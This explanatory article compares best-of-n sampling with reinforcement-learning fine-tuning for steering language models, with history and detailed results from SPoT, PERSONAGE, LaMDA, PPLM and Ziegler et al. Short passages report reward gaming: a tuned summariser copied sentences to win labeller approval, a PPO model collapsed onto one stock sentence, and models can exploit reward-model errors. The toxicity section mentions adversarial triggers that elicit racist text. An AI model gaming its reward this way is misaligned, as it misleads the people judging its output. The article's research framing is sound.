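# Best-of-n sampling versus reinforcement learning for controlling generated text

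## What are the two ways of steering a text generator?

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning are two methods for making a language model produce text with a desired property, such as a polite tone, a given topic or a correct answer. Both start with the same model and need a second program that scores each text. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates several texts for one prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to adjust the model itself, so that a single text from it is likely to score well.

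### Language models and sampling

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each token that could come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it:

$$p_\theta(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

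The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it (often billions of them); $s_t$ is the token at position t, and $s_{<t}$ is everything before it. Given a prompt, the model defines a distribution over possible responses. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) defines a language model this way, as a map from prompts to distributions over responses. This definition is useful because both steering methods turn one such distribution into another.

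To write a text, the computer draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. Two runs on the same prompt therefore usually differ, and a setting called temperature controls how much. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, they have about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and near zero the more likely token wins almost every time. Choosing among samples is only useful if the samples differ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as common temperatures for generating candidates.

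By default, a model continues a prompt the way its training text tended to. Controllable generation is the attempt to make the text meet conditions the user sets. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) includes safety, sentiment, thematic consistency and linguistic style among these conditions, and it also requires the text to stay helpful, fluent and diverse. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) reviewed 110 papers that propose a control method and found that sentiment, topic and required keywords were the most common targets. Developers of chat assistants also want replies that people prefer to the alternatives, which is a vaguer target.

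### Scorers

A scorer is anything that takes a prompt and a text and returns a number. The simplest kind is an attribute classifier, which estimates the probability that a text has some property, such as being positive or toxic. Two classifiers can give very different results on the same texts, so Lorandi and Belz averaged three of them for each property.

Mathematics and programming allow a stricter scorer, an automatic check that compares an answer with the known one or runs the code against tests, then returns 1 or 0. Liu and colleagues note that such checks capture a narrow notion of quality and leave out helpfulness, tone and style.

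For those, developers usually train a reward model, a scorer fitted to comparisons. An annotator reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal reply from scratch. (Another AI model can make the comparisons instead, at lower cost and with biases of its own.) The developer then takes a pretrained language model, replaces its output layer with one that returns a single number $r(x, y)$ for prompt x and reply y, and adjusts the weights until the numbers agree with the choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a judge prefers one reply to another at $\sigma(\text{difference in scores})$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Writing $y_c$ for the chosen reply and $y_r$ for the rejected one, training minimises this loss, averaged over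 all comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen reply scores 2 points higher than the other, the model gives the human choice a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are tied, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, so training changes the model mostly in response to the pairs it gets wrong.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every reply to one prompt would not change the result. As Jacobson and colleagues point out, this means raw scores are not comparable across prompts. A score of 3 may mean a poor reply to one question and an excellent reply to another. This doesn't affect best-of-n, which only compares replies to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning, subtracting each prompt's average score removes the problem.

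Lambert distinguishes two variants of the standard reward model that are used for reasoning tasks. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution ends in the right answer, and a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning.

### Best-of-n sampling

With a scorer in hand, the algorithm has three steps.

1. Draw n candidates independently from the starting model, all for the same prompt.
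2. Score each candidate.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score and discard the rest.

In symbols, the output is $y^* = \arg\max_i r(x, y_i)$ for i from 1 to n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) calls the method widely used. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often use related techniques.

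None of the three steps changes the model's weights. Anyone who can sample from a model and score the results can run best-of-n, even without access to the model's internals. It also works on a model already tuned with reinforcement learning. Because the candidates do not depend on each other, a server with enough spare capacity can generate them all at once.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. For language models, the trial is a text and the reward is its score. RL fine-tuning begins with the starting model and repeats a loop:

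1. Sample texts from the current model for a batch of prompts.
2. Score them.
3. Subtract an average from each score. The remainder is the text's advantage, positive for a text that did better than expected and negative for one that did worse.
4. Adjust the weights so that texts with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less, while penalising drift from the starting model.

The adjustment in the fourth step follows what researchers call the policy gradient ("policy" being the field's word for the model under training, written $\pi_\theta$):

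$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights to make text y more probable. The advantage A determines whether to move that way or the opposite way, and how far. Methods differ in how they get the average. Some, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), sample a group of texts for each prompt and use the group's mean score. The standard form of GRPO also divides each score's difference from the mean by the spread of the scores. Older methods train an additional network to predict the score.

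That older option usually goes with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced for robots and video games. Sampling takes a lot of computation, so it helps to take several gradient steps on each batch. But the batch came from the old weights, and repeated steps can push the model much too far. PPO tracks the ratio between the new and the old probability of each sampled action, which for a language model is a token. Once an action with a positive advantage has become more than, say, 1.2 times as probable as before, the objective goes flat and that action stops contributing to the update. The same happens when an action with a negative advantage falls below 0.8 times its old probability. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1, PPO with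 this clipping averaged 0.82. The same algorithm with no limit averaged −0.39, which was negative because of a collapse on one of the seven tasks.

Clipping limits each update relative to the last one. It does not stop many small updates from adding up, and for that RL fine-tuning usually has a separate penalty in its objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

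The first term is the average score of the model's texts. The second is β, a strength that the developer sets, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the current model π from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

To estimate the KL divergence, we sample many texts from the steered model, take the logarithm of how many times more probable each text is under the steered model than under the starting model, and average the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when the steered model favours texts that the starting model would hardly ever write. It also applies to best-of-n sampling, because the selected texts follow a distribution too.

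The penalty is used because a reward model's scores are only estimates, and a language model that moves far enough from its starting point may produce texts that score well because of errors in those estimates. This is less of a concern when the scorer is an automatic check, and Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have stopped using the penalty.

### One prompt through both methods

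Suppose the prompt asks for a polite refusal of a dinner invitation. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the starting model can write only four replies, each with probability 25%, and that four draws happen to produce each reply once. The scores are invented.

| Candidate | Score | Advantage | Probability after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "No." | −1.0 | −1.5 | 21.3% |
| B. "I can't come that day." | 0.4 | −0.1 | 24.5% |
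| C. "Thank you for asking me. I can't come that day, but I hope it goes well." | 2.6 | +2.1 | 30.6% |
| D. "Thank you! I'll see what I can do." | 0.0 | −0.5 | 23.6% |

Best-of-4 returns C, so the user immediately sees a courteous refusal. The model doesn't change. If the same request arrives again, the computer draws four new candidates, and about one time in three (0.75 to the fourth power) C is not among them.

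Reinforcement learning subtracts the mean of the same four scores, 0.5, from each score to get the advantages in the table. The last column shows the effect of one gradient step of size 0.4 on a toy model that stores one adjustable number per reply. C becomes more probable and the other replies less probable, most of all A. The average score of a single sample rises from 0.50 to 0.68, and the KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.009 nats. The model still writes something other than C more than two-thirds of the time, so a useful change takes many rounds. C is already 1.22 times as probable as before, so under PPO's clipping at 1.2 it would contribute nothing to further updates until the model had produced a new batch.

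The drift penalty does nothing in the first step because the current model is still the same as the starting model. In the next step, with β at 0.5, it would take 0.10 off C's score and add 0.08 to A's, because C is now more common than it was at the start and A is rarer.

A real model uses the same weights for all texts and prompts, rather than a separate number for each reply, so an update that favours C will probably also make thanks and good wishes more likely when someone declines a job offer. This effect on other prompts is much of the reason for training, but it can also change behaviour nobody meant to change.

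The two methods also use compute at different times. Best-of-n sampling generates and scores n candidates for every request, so the scorer has to stay in service. Reinforcement learning uses a large amount of compute once, during training, after which each reply takes a single sample and the scorer is no longer needed.

### Rejection sampling and token-level guidance

Many writers use "rejection sampling" loosely to mean best-of-n. In statistics, the term means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample, accepting or rejecting each draw by a fixed test, and continuing until a draw passes. With a scorer, the simplest test is a minimum score. Every text returned then meets that minimum, but the number of draws needed isn't known in advance. Best-of-n has a fixed number of draws and no minimum score, so if all n candidates are rude, it returns the least rude. Adaptive versions of best-of-n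 fall between the two. Jacobson and colleagues describe methods that generate replies one at a time or in batches and stop once a score is high enough.

People who train language models use the term in yet another way. Lambert explains that they mostly mean a training method in which they generate candidates, keep the ones that a reward model scores highest, and fine-tune the model on those. The first two steps are the same as in best-of-n, but the third changes the model's weights, which best-of-n never does.

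Token-level guidance intervenes earlier than best-of-n. Lorandi and Belz compare several such systems, including PPLM, GeDi and DExperts, which shift the probabilities of the next token towards the wanted attribute during generation. The starting model's weights can stay fixed, as in best-of-n, but the steering has to work from an unfinished text. For example, a sentence that opens with "No" may turn out to be a polite refusal, which can be detected by scoring the complete sentence.

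## Where did generating many candidates and choosing one come from?

### Rules that overgenerate, statistics that choose

Programs that wrote English in the early 1990s mostly used hand-written rules to turn a representation of meaning into grammatical sentences. The rules needed details that the representation often lacked. Kevin Knight and his colleagues, for example, were building a system to translate Japanese newspapers, and Japanese often leaves open whether a noun is singular or plural, definite or indefinite. The English rules then had to choose between "the company", "a company" and "companies" without that information. They could default to "the", but "the" is only about twice as common as "a" and "an" together, so that default is frequently wrong.

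Knight and Hatzivassiloglou (1995), in *Two-Level, Many-Paths Generation*, had the rules produce all the versions and used statistics to choose. Their scorer was a bigram model, which estimates how likely each word is to follow the word before it. They fitted it to 46 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and scored a sentence S by adding up the logarithms:

$$\log P(S) = \sum_i \log P(w_i \mid w_{i-1})$$

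They also added half a point per word to each sentence's score, because longer sentences always get lower probabilities. In their first experiment, putting a short Japanese sentence into English involved seven choices between two options and three choices among three, which makes $2^7 \times 3^3 = 3{,}456$ possible sentences. The program generated all of them. "The new company plans to launch it in February" came first with a score of −13.6, while "The new companies have as a goal the foundation at February" came 400th with −23.8.

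This scorer measured only how much a sentence resembled newspaper English. It ignored the Japanese, on the assumption that the rules had already got the meaning right. The rules could therefore allow ungrammatical sentences such as "Him saw I", but Knight and Hatzivassiloglou never saw such a sentence ranked first. Other errors did get through, because a bigram model compares only neighbouring words. It could give a good score to "I only hires men who is good pilots."

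Writing out every candidate soon becomes impossible, since twenty or thirty open choices can multiply into billions of sentences. Knight and Hatzivassiloglou therefore stored the candidates as a word lattice, a network in which every path from start to finish is a sentence and paths share common words. One newspaper sentence produced a lattice of 267 nodes with about 4.8 quintillion paths, and the program found a good one in under two minutes. This method requires a score that can be added up word by word. If the score can only be computed from the complete text, candidates must be generated one at a time.

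Irene Langkilde and Knight took the idea further in 1998 with a system called Nitrogen. *Controlling User Perceptions of Linguistic Style* (Mairesse and Walker, 2011) describes it as the seminal work in this line. According to the paper, Nitrogen uses very loose rules to generate more paraphrases of an incomplete meaning than it needs, then ranks them with a statistical language model.

### SPoT and learning from human ratings

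A common sentence is not necessarily a good one. *SPoT* (Walker, Rambow and Rogati, 2001) replaced the language model with a ranker trained on people's opinions. The program was a sentence planner for a spoken travel-booking system at AT&T, which means it decided how to pack a list of things to say into one or more sentences. In one exchange, the system had to confirm the departure city, destination, month and day, and ask what time the caller wanted to leave.

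Earlier planners needed elaborate rules to produce a single good plan. SPoT's generator combined the pieces more or less at random, by merging clauses, joining them with "and", making one a relative clause or starting a new sentence. It produced 12 to 20 plans per input, many of them clumsy. Two judges rated 1,868 plans for 100 inputs on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then averaged the ratings and turned them into pairs in which plan x was better than plan y for the same input.

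A boosting algorithm, RankBoost, learned from the pairs. It described each plan by 3,291 features, such as the number of pronouns, and built a score F by adding or subtracting points for simple conditions on them. (Two or more pronouns cost a plan 0.85 points.) At each step the algorithm changed whichever weight would most reduce this loss:

$$\sum_{(x,y)} e^{-(F(x) - F(y))}$$

The researchers tested the ranker on inputs it had not seen in training. The plans it chose had an average human rating of 4.56, compared with 2.76 for a random choice from the same candidates and 4.82 for the judges' favourites. The ranker therefore achieved 87% of the possible improvement over random choice.

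Reward models learn from human comparisons in nearly the same way as SPoT's ranker. RankBoost's loss penalizes bad mistakes more heavily than the Bradley–Terry loss. Ranking a pair the wrong way round by 2 points gives a loss of 7.4 instead of 2.1. More importantly, a reward model can score any text, whereas SPoT's features came from the sentence structures of one travel system.

Because two judges may have unusual tastes, Rambow, Rogati and Walker (2001), in *Evaluating a Trainable Sentence Planner for a Spoken Dialogue System*, asked 60 colleagues to rate SPoT alongside five other ways of producing the same utterances. SPoT averaged 3.9 out of 5, level with the working system's hand-written templates. Two rule-based planners got 3.5 and 3.4, and a planner that used one sentence per item got 3.0. SPoT's random generator got 2.7 without the ranker, so adding the ranker raised the average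 rating by 1.2 points with no change to the generator. Engineers had refined the templates over about 18 months, while collecting the ratings for SPoT took three person-days.

### PERSONAGE: select, or train the generator?

SPoT ranked candidates by general quality, but Mairesse and Walker (2007), in *PERSONAGE*, wanted to control style, specifically how extraverted a speaker seems. Their generator recommended New York restaurants. Judges gave "Err... it seems to me that Le Marais isn't as bad as the others" an extraversion rating of 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 7. A gushing recommendation of the same restaurant, full of "basically" and "actually", got 6.17. The generator had 29 adjustable parameters, later 67, for features such as the amount of detail, hedges, exclamation marks and the share of positive remarks.

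In their 2007 paper, Mairesse and Walker tried two ways of using the parameters. The first was to set them by hand, based on psychological research into how introverts and extraverts talk. This worked well, with average ratings of 2.96 for "introvert" utterances and 5.98 for "extravert" ones. The second was overgeneration and selection. The program would produce utterances with random settings, a regression model would predict the extraversion rating of each, and the program would return the one closest to a target, which could be any point on the scale rather than the highest score. The model's predictions had a correlation of .59 with the average human rating, about the same as the .57 between one judge and another. But this tested only the regression model. Mairesse and Walker did not have people rate the utterances it would select, and they left a direct comparison of the two methods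 to future work.

A year later, *Trainable Generation of Big-Five Personality Styles through Data-driven Parameter Estimation* (Mairesse and Walker, 2008) introduced a third version, which learned to set the parameters itself. It covered all the "Big Five" personality traits from psychology: extraversion, emotional stability, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. The 2011 article calls this version PERSONAGE-PE, for parameter estimation, and the selecting version PERSONAGE-OS, for overgenerate and score.

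Both versions learn from random utterances, the settings used to generate each one, and the judges' ratings. PERSONAGE-OS learns to predict the ratings from the utterance. PERSONAGE-PE has a separate model for each parameter, which predicts its setting from the five personality scores. To get a nervous speaker, the user enters a low target for emotional stability, and the models predict the settings. The stuttering parameter, for example, rises from .17 at a neutral target to .62 at the lowest. The generator then runs once, without a scorer.

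In that respect PERSONAGE-PE resembles a model after RL fine-tuning, but it learned from one fixed batch of random utterances, not through reinforcement learning's repeated rounds of generating new ones and having them scored. In 2011, Mairesse and Walker suggested reinforcement learning for another component, the dialogue manager, with personality judgments as the objective.

To test PERSONAGE-PE, 24 students rated 50 of its utterances, each aimed at an extreme on two traits. The correlations between the intended personality and the average rating were:

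| Trait | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | .80 |
| Agreeableness | .68 |
| Emotional stability | .64 |
| Openness to experience | .41 (not significant) |
| Conscientiousness | −.02 |

These are good results for three traits, but averaging over 24 people removes much of the noise, and the extraversion figure for individual ratings was only .45. All the targets also lay near the ends of the scale, and the students did not reliably perceive the smaller intended differences among utterances aimed at the same end. PERSONAGE-PE could produce utterances that sounded introverted or extraverted, but the experiment gave little evidence that it could make them slightly more extraverted on request.

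The scorer in PERSONAGE-OS predicted the ratings of new random utterances with correlations of .52 for agreeableness, .37 for extraversion and .29 for emotional stability. These are not comparable with the .68, .80 and .64 above, which measure how well finished utterances hit extreme targets, so the higher numbers don't show that the trained generator is better.

The 2011 article contains an indirect test of selection. For each of 20 requests, judges rated eight random utterances, and Mairesse and Walker noted the lowest and highest rating on each trait to see whether their training data covered the scale. This is in effect best-of-8 sampling with human judges as the scorer. The table gives average ratings for the low and high end of each trait.

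| Trait | Hand-set parameters | Most extreme of 8 random utterances | PERSONAGE-PE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 2.96 / 5.98 | 3.60 / 6.23 | 3.69 / 5.06 |
| Emotional stability | 3.29 / 5.96 | 3.05 / 6.25 | 3.75 / 4.75 |
| Agreeableness | 3.41 / 5.66 | 3.26 / 6.01 | 3.42 / 4.33 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.71 / 5.53 | 3.11 / 5.93 | 4.16 / 4.15 |
| Openness to experience | 2.89 / 4.21 | 2.28 / 5.48 | 3.71 / 4.06 |

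The best of eight random utterances conveyed the intended trait more strongly than the hand-set parameters did in nine cases out of ten. The exception was introversion, because random utterances tended to sound extraverted (they averaged 5.02 in the 2007 study) and a strongly introverted one seldom turned up among eight. The comparison makes selection look better than it is, because picking the highest of eight ratings also picks up lucky errors in the ratings, and an automatic scorer would choose less well than the judges did. PERSONAGE-PE also had the harder task of conveying two traits at once, and a different group of people rated it. Still, the random utterances included good candidates to choose from.

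Mairesse and Walker's main argument against selection was that it takes too much computation. An exhaustive search of PERSONAGE's settings would have to generate and score more than $2^{67}$ combinations, or about 150 quintillion. They thought direct generation might be the only option for a system that has to speak in real time. This is a strong objection to exhaustive search, but best-of-n scores only n samples, and the table suggests that a few samples can cover much of the range.

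They also saw an advantage in selection, because a ranker scores the finished utterance and can use properties that result from several decisions together, such as sentence length. PERSONAGE-PE instead predicts each parameter separately. One random utterance, "Err... I am sure you would like Chanpen Thai!", shows the difficulty. The hesitation suggests an introvert, while the exclamation mark suggests an extravert. Each choice may be reasonable by itself, so only a scorer that evaluates them together can penalize the combination.

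They proposed combining the methods by adding some randomness to the trained parameter models, using them to produce a few candidates already close to the target, and ranking those. Running best-of-n on an RL fine-tuned model follows the same plan.

### Neural dialogue systems

By 2015, neural networks could learn to reply to messages from millions of recorded conversations. Their replies were grammatical but dull. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) reports that one such network, given the message "What are you doing?", ranked "I don't know" as its top reply. That reply fits almost any question, so it is common in the training data and the network gives it a high probability. Better replies, such as "I'm going home", were further down the network's list of candidates.

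Li and colleagues reranked the list by a form of mutual information, a measure of how much the message and the reply reveal about each other. For a message S and a reply T, the score is

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(T \mid S) + \lambda \log p(S \mid T)$$

plus a term for length. The first part is the usual probability of the reply given the message. The second comes from another network, trained in reverse to predict the message from the reply. "I'm going home" makes "What are you doing?" a fairly likely question, whereas "I don't know" could follow nearly anything, so its second term is low. The weight λ sets the balance. Because the reverse network needs a complete reply, the score can't guide the writing word by word, and Li and colleagues had to generate first and choose afterwards.

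On Twitter conversations, reranking raised BLEU, which measures overlap with human replies, from 4.31 to 5.22, and raised the proportion of distinct word pairs in the output from .107 to .270. Human judges, who were told to favour specific replies over generic ones, preferred the reranked replies by a modest margin. On film dialogue, reranking raised BLEU less, from 1.28 to 1.44, and a variant that penalised generic wording during generation did better, at 1.74. Li and colleagues attributed this to the candidates. The original network's replies to film dialogue were so cautious that four stock phrases made up 32% of them, and a reranker can only choose from the candidates it is given.

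Building the list with beam search made this worse. Beam search extends the most probable partial replies in parallel, and the ones it keeps are often near-copies of one another. *Learning to Decode for Future Success* (2017) notes that by the time the search has finished, it can be too late for reranking to have much effect.

Google's chatbot Meena drew its candidates by random sampling instead, a method called sample-and-rank. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes using it for the first version of a much larger chatbot. The model samples 16 replies independently, drawing each token from the 40 most probable, and returns the reply with the best score for probability and length. This is modern best-of-16 sampling, except that the score still measures likelihood, as it did in 1995.

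Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, scored Meena by averaging the percentage of its replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific to the conversation. The basic model scored 72%, a version with a filter and better-tuned sampling scored 79%, and people scored 86%. Those figures don't separate the filter's contribution from that of the tuning. The specificity measure was needed because a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time, more often than a neural chatbot at 62%. A ranker trained only to prefer sensible replies could easily have brought back the dullness that Li and colleagues were trying to remove.

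In the full LaMDA system, Thoppilan and colleagues used learned judgments instead of likelihood to choose among candidates. Crowdworkers labelled whether replies were safe, sensible, specific and interesting. The researchers then fine-tuned LaMDA on these labels so that it could score the candidates it wrote. It discarded those it classified as unsafe and ranked the rest by quality. If a model often writes unsafe replies, this filter may leave few candidates to rank. Thoppilan and colleagues found that larger models wrote better replies, but that size alone improved safety much less. Fine-tuning, including the filter, improved safety significantly, though not to the level of human replies.

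## How well does choosing among samples control topic, sentiment and toxicity?

The LaMDA experiments tested a filter together with fine-tuning, so they don't show how much choosing among samples achieves by itself. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) isolated that effect in OpenAI's language model GPT-2. They introduced PPLM, a steering method that can also rank several samples, and tested steering and ranking separately and together.

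### Ranking and steering in PPLM

PPLM works with very small scorers. For a topic, it needs only a list of words. The score is the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to the listed words $w_i$ as the next token:

$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log \sum_i p_{t+1}[w_i]$$

For sentiment, the researchers trained a one-layer classifier on sentences from film reviews.

Steering applies the scorer at every token. The program calculates which changes to GPT-2's stored activations (the numbers through which earlier words influence later ones) would raise the score, and shifts them slightly in that direction, three to ten times per token. GPT-2's weights stay fixed. Two further terms keep the next-token probabilities close to the original ones, because large shifts ruin the text. With science as the topic and "The potato" as the opening, GPT-2 wrote a passage about health research at the usual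 strength, but repeated "experiment" over and over at ten times that strength.

For ranking, the program drew ten samples at a time, dropped repetitive ones and kept those with the highest scores. For topics, it kept the best three of ten. For sentiment, it drew three batches of ten and kept the best text from each, which is ordinary best-of-10. Annotators then compared texts in pairs, judged whether one, both or neither matched the wanted attribute, and rated fluency from 1 to 5. The researchers ran the same test on a third attribute, clickbait style.

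| Method | On topic | Right sentiment | Clickbait | Fluency (topic / sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2, one sample | 11.1% | 19.3% | 36.3% | 3.60 / 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 41.5% | 48.9% | 3.68 / 3.65 |
| Steering only | 46.9% | 39.6% | 33.3% | 3.39 / 2.79 |
| Steering and ranking | 51.7% | 73.7% | 60.7% | 3.52 / 3.29 |

Ranking did little for topic control, where most of the improvement came from steering. For sentiment, ranking was slightly more accurate than steering and kept the text fluent, whereas steering alone lowered fluency by three-quarters of a point. Combining them raised sentiment accuracy by 54 points, compared with 22 for ranking alone and 20 for steering alone. This supports Mairesse and Walker's earlier proposal to generate candidates close to the target and then rank them.

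The percentages are partly relative, because an annotator's opinion of a text can depend on the text beside it. Steering with ranking scored 73.7% for sentiment in this experiment, but 61.1% and 70.0% when the researchers paired it with other systems. The differences were smaller when measured with a separate classifier that could only label a text positive or negative. The four rows of the table scored 52.2%, 62.2%, 64.4% and 78.8% on that measure.

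### Why ranking worked better for sentiment

Dathathri and colleagues explain the difference by how often plain GPT-2 produces the wanted kind of text, because a ranker needs good candidates to choose from. Without steering, GPT-2 often writes something negative but seldom writes about religion or the military.

The results for each attribute in their supplement only partly fit the explanation. Plain GPT-2 wrote negative text 34.8% of the time but positive text only 3.7%, less often than it wrote about any of the seven topics. Ranking still raised positive text to 28.1%, but it raised military text only from 4.4% to 5.0%, and text about space fell from 7.2% to 5.0%.

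Part of the reason is that keeping one text in ten is stricter than keeping three. The scorers also differed in quality. If the sentiment classifier had always agreed with the annotators, the best of ten samples would have been positive about 31% of the time, so the actual 28.1% is close to the limit. With the same samples, a perfect topic scorer that kept three of ten would have reached about 34%, roughly double the actual 15.8%. A word list is a crude topic scorer because a text can use the words without being about the topic. For example, one of PPLM's steered passages on "space" described the seating space in a pizza restaurant.

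The sentiment classifier also made errors. For negative text, ranking reached 54.8%, while a perfect scorer would have reached nearly 99%. All these figures are rough because there were only 45 texts per sentiment, but they suggest that the scorer's quality mattered at least as much as how rare the text was.

### Toxicity

Dathathri and colleagues also used PPLM to reduce toxic output, by steering away from text that a classifier recognised as toxic. They tested three short prompts that each named an ethnic group, and "triggers", strings that other researchers had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. Steering reduced the share of toxic outputs after triggers from 63.6% to 4.6%. For the three short prompts, the share fell from 10% to 6% on one and from 12% to 4% on another, but rose from 8% to 10% on the third.

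This experiment took one sample per prompt, so it didn't test selection directly, but selection would probably have done well. If each sample after a trigger independently had a 63.6% chance of being toxic, all ten samples in a batch would be toxic only about 1% of the time, so a perfect classifier would find an acceptable one about 99% of the time. Real classifiers make mistakes, however, and the triggers probably differ in strength. A trigger that nearly always produces toxic text would leave the ranker with few or no acceptable samples.

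### A weak test of reinforcement learning

The PPLM experiments included one model trained by reinforcement learning, a GPT-2 tuned to write positive text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). In paired comparisons, annotators judged 13.3% of its texts positive (26.7% according to the supplement), against 84.4% for PPLM with steering and ranking. The separate classifier labeled 77.8% of the tuned model's texts positive, far more than the annotators did.

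The tuned model's output also had a perplexity of 217, compared with about 42 for plain GPT-2. Perplexity measures how badly another language model predicts a text, and high values often indicate odd or broken writing. But it isn't a reliable measure of quality. Lorandi and Belz measured a perplexity above 1,900 for the output of Falcon, a large chat model, yet the same texts ranked in the upper half of their comparison on a fluency measure that corrects for rare words.

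The systems in this comparison differed in more than their control method, so the result doesn't show that ranking and steering beat reinforcement learning. The tuned model was trained with a different reward, based on people's choices of happy continuations for passages from novels. Its training prompts were 32 to 64 tokens long, while the PPLM test used short openings such as "The potato". The comparison covered only positive sentiment, with 45 texts from each system. The version that Ziegler and colleagues released has 124 million parameters, so the tuned model was probably smaller than the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 that PPLM steered. A fair test would give both methods the same starting model and scorer, as the studies in a later section do.

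### What Ziegler and colleagues found

Their own main experiments used a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, which they first fine-tuned on novels. The model read an excerpt and wrote 24 more tokens. For each excerpt, a labeller saw four continuations from the starting model and picked the best $y_b$, where "best" meant either most positive and happy or most vividly descriptive. From 5,000 such choices for each style, the researchers trained a reward model with this loss, which extends the Bradley–Terry loss to four options:

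$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x, y_i)}}$$

They then ran PPO for two million continuations with a KL penalty. Labellers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The researchers chose a target divergence of 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness. A controller raised the penalty's strength, β, by up to 2% per step when the divergence was above the target, and lowered it when the divergence was below.

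Labellers preferred the tuned model to the starting model for 88% of excerpts on sentiment and 86% on descriptiveness. Training on four times as many comparisons gave no further improvement. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model using a classifier of Amazon reviews as its reward. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time, which suggests that positive sentiment in a review differs from happiness in a novel. PPLM's sentiment classifier may have had the same weakness, since it was trained on film reviews.

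The paper uses sampling to check the training, but it has no best-of-n baseline. With the Amazon classifier as the reward, the researchers drew many continuations from the starting model and weighted them by their scores to estimate the highest reward possible at each divergence from that model. After training on two million continuations, PPO's reward was clearly below this limit, and longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences, the sampling estimate took too much computation, while the trained model's reward kept rising.

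Ziegler and colleagues also applied the method to summaries, where it mostly taught the model to copy. After 60,000 comparisons, the tuned model copied whole sentences 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones for 84% of articles. The researchers suspect some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

### Training towards a distribution

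Suppose that a text earns a reward of 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A model that always writes the same positive sentence then gets the highest possible average reward. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, avoid this by first defining how often each text should appear. If $a(x)$ is the starting model's probability of text x, and $b(x)$ is 1 when the text meets the constraint and 0 when it doesn't, their target is

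$$p(x) = \frac{a(x)\,b(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x a(x)\,b(x)$$

Texts that don't satisfy the constraint get probability zero. The others keep their relative frequencies, so a sentence that was twice as common as another remains so. Among all distributions that always satisfy the constraint, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. Z is the probability that a sample from the starting model satisfies the constraint.

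Rejection sampling from the starting model already produces this distribution, but if the hit rate is one in a thousand, each text takes a thousand attempts on average. Khalifa and colleagues train a model to approximate p with single samples. Their update resembles the policy gradient, with the reward replaced by a ratio:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{a(x)\,b(x)}{q(x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)$$

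Here q is the model that generates the training samples, and the program replaces it with the current model whenever that model is closer to the target. If q generates one passing sentence far too often, the large denominator gives each copy little weight. With a plain reward of 1, every copy would get full weight, and that sentence could displace the others.

The researchers compared distributional training with reward-maximising training on 17 constraints for GPT-2, including single words, word lists and classifier labels such as "very positive". Reinforcement learning without a penalty quickly reached the highest rewards, but its text was repetitive. Ziegler and colleagues' version of PPO, which has a KL penalty, satisfied the constraints slightly more often than distributional training, but its output was less diverse and its training less stable. Under the "very positive" constraint,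 for example, 4,418 of the PPO model's 10,000 texts were the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!", and 3,560 were copies of another.

Distributional training produced the most diverse text overall, but when the researchers stopped it, some samples still failed the constraint.

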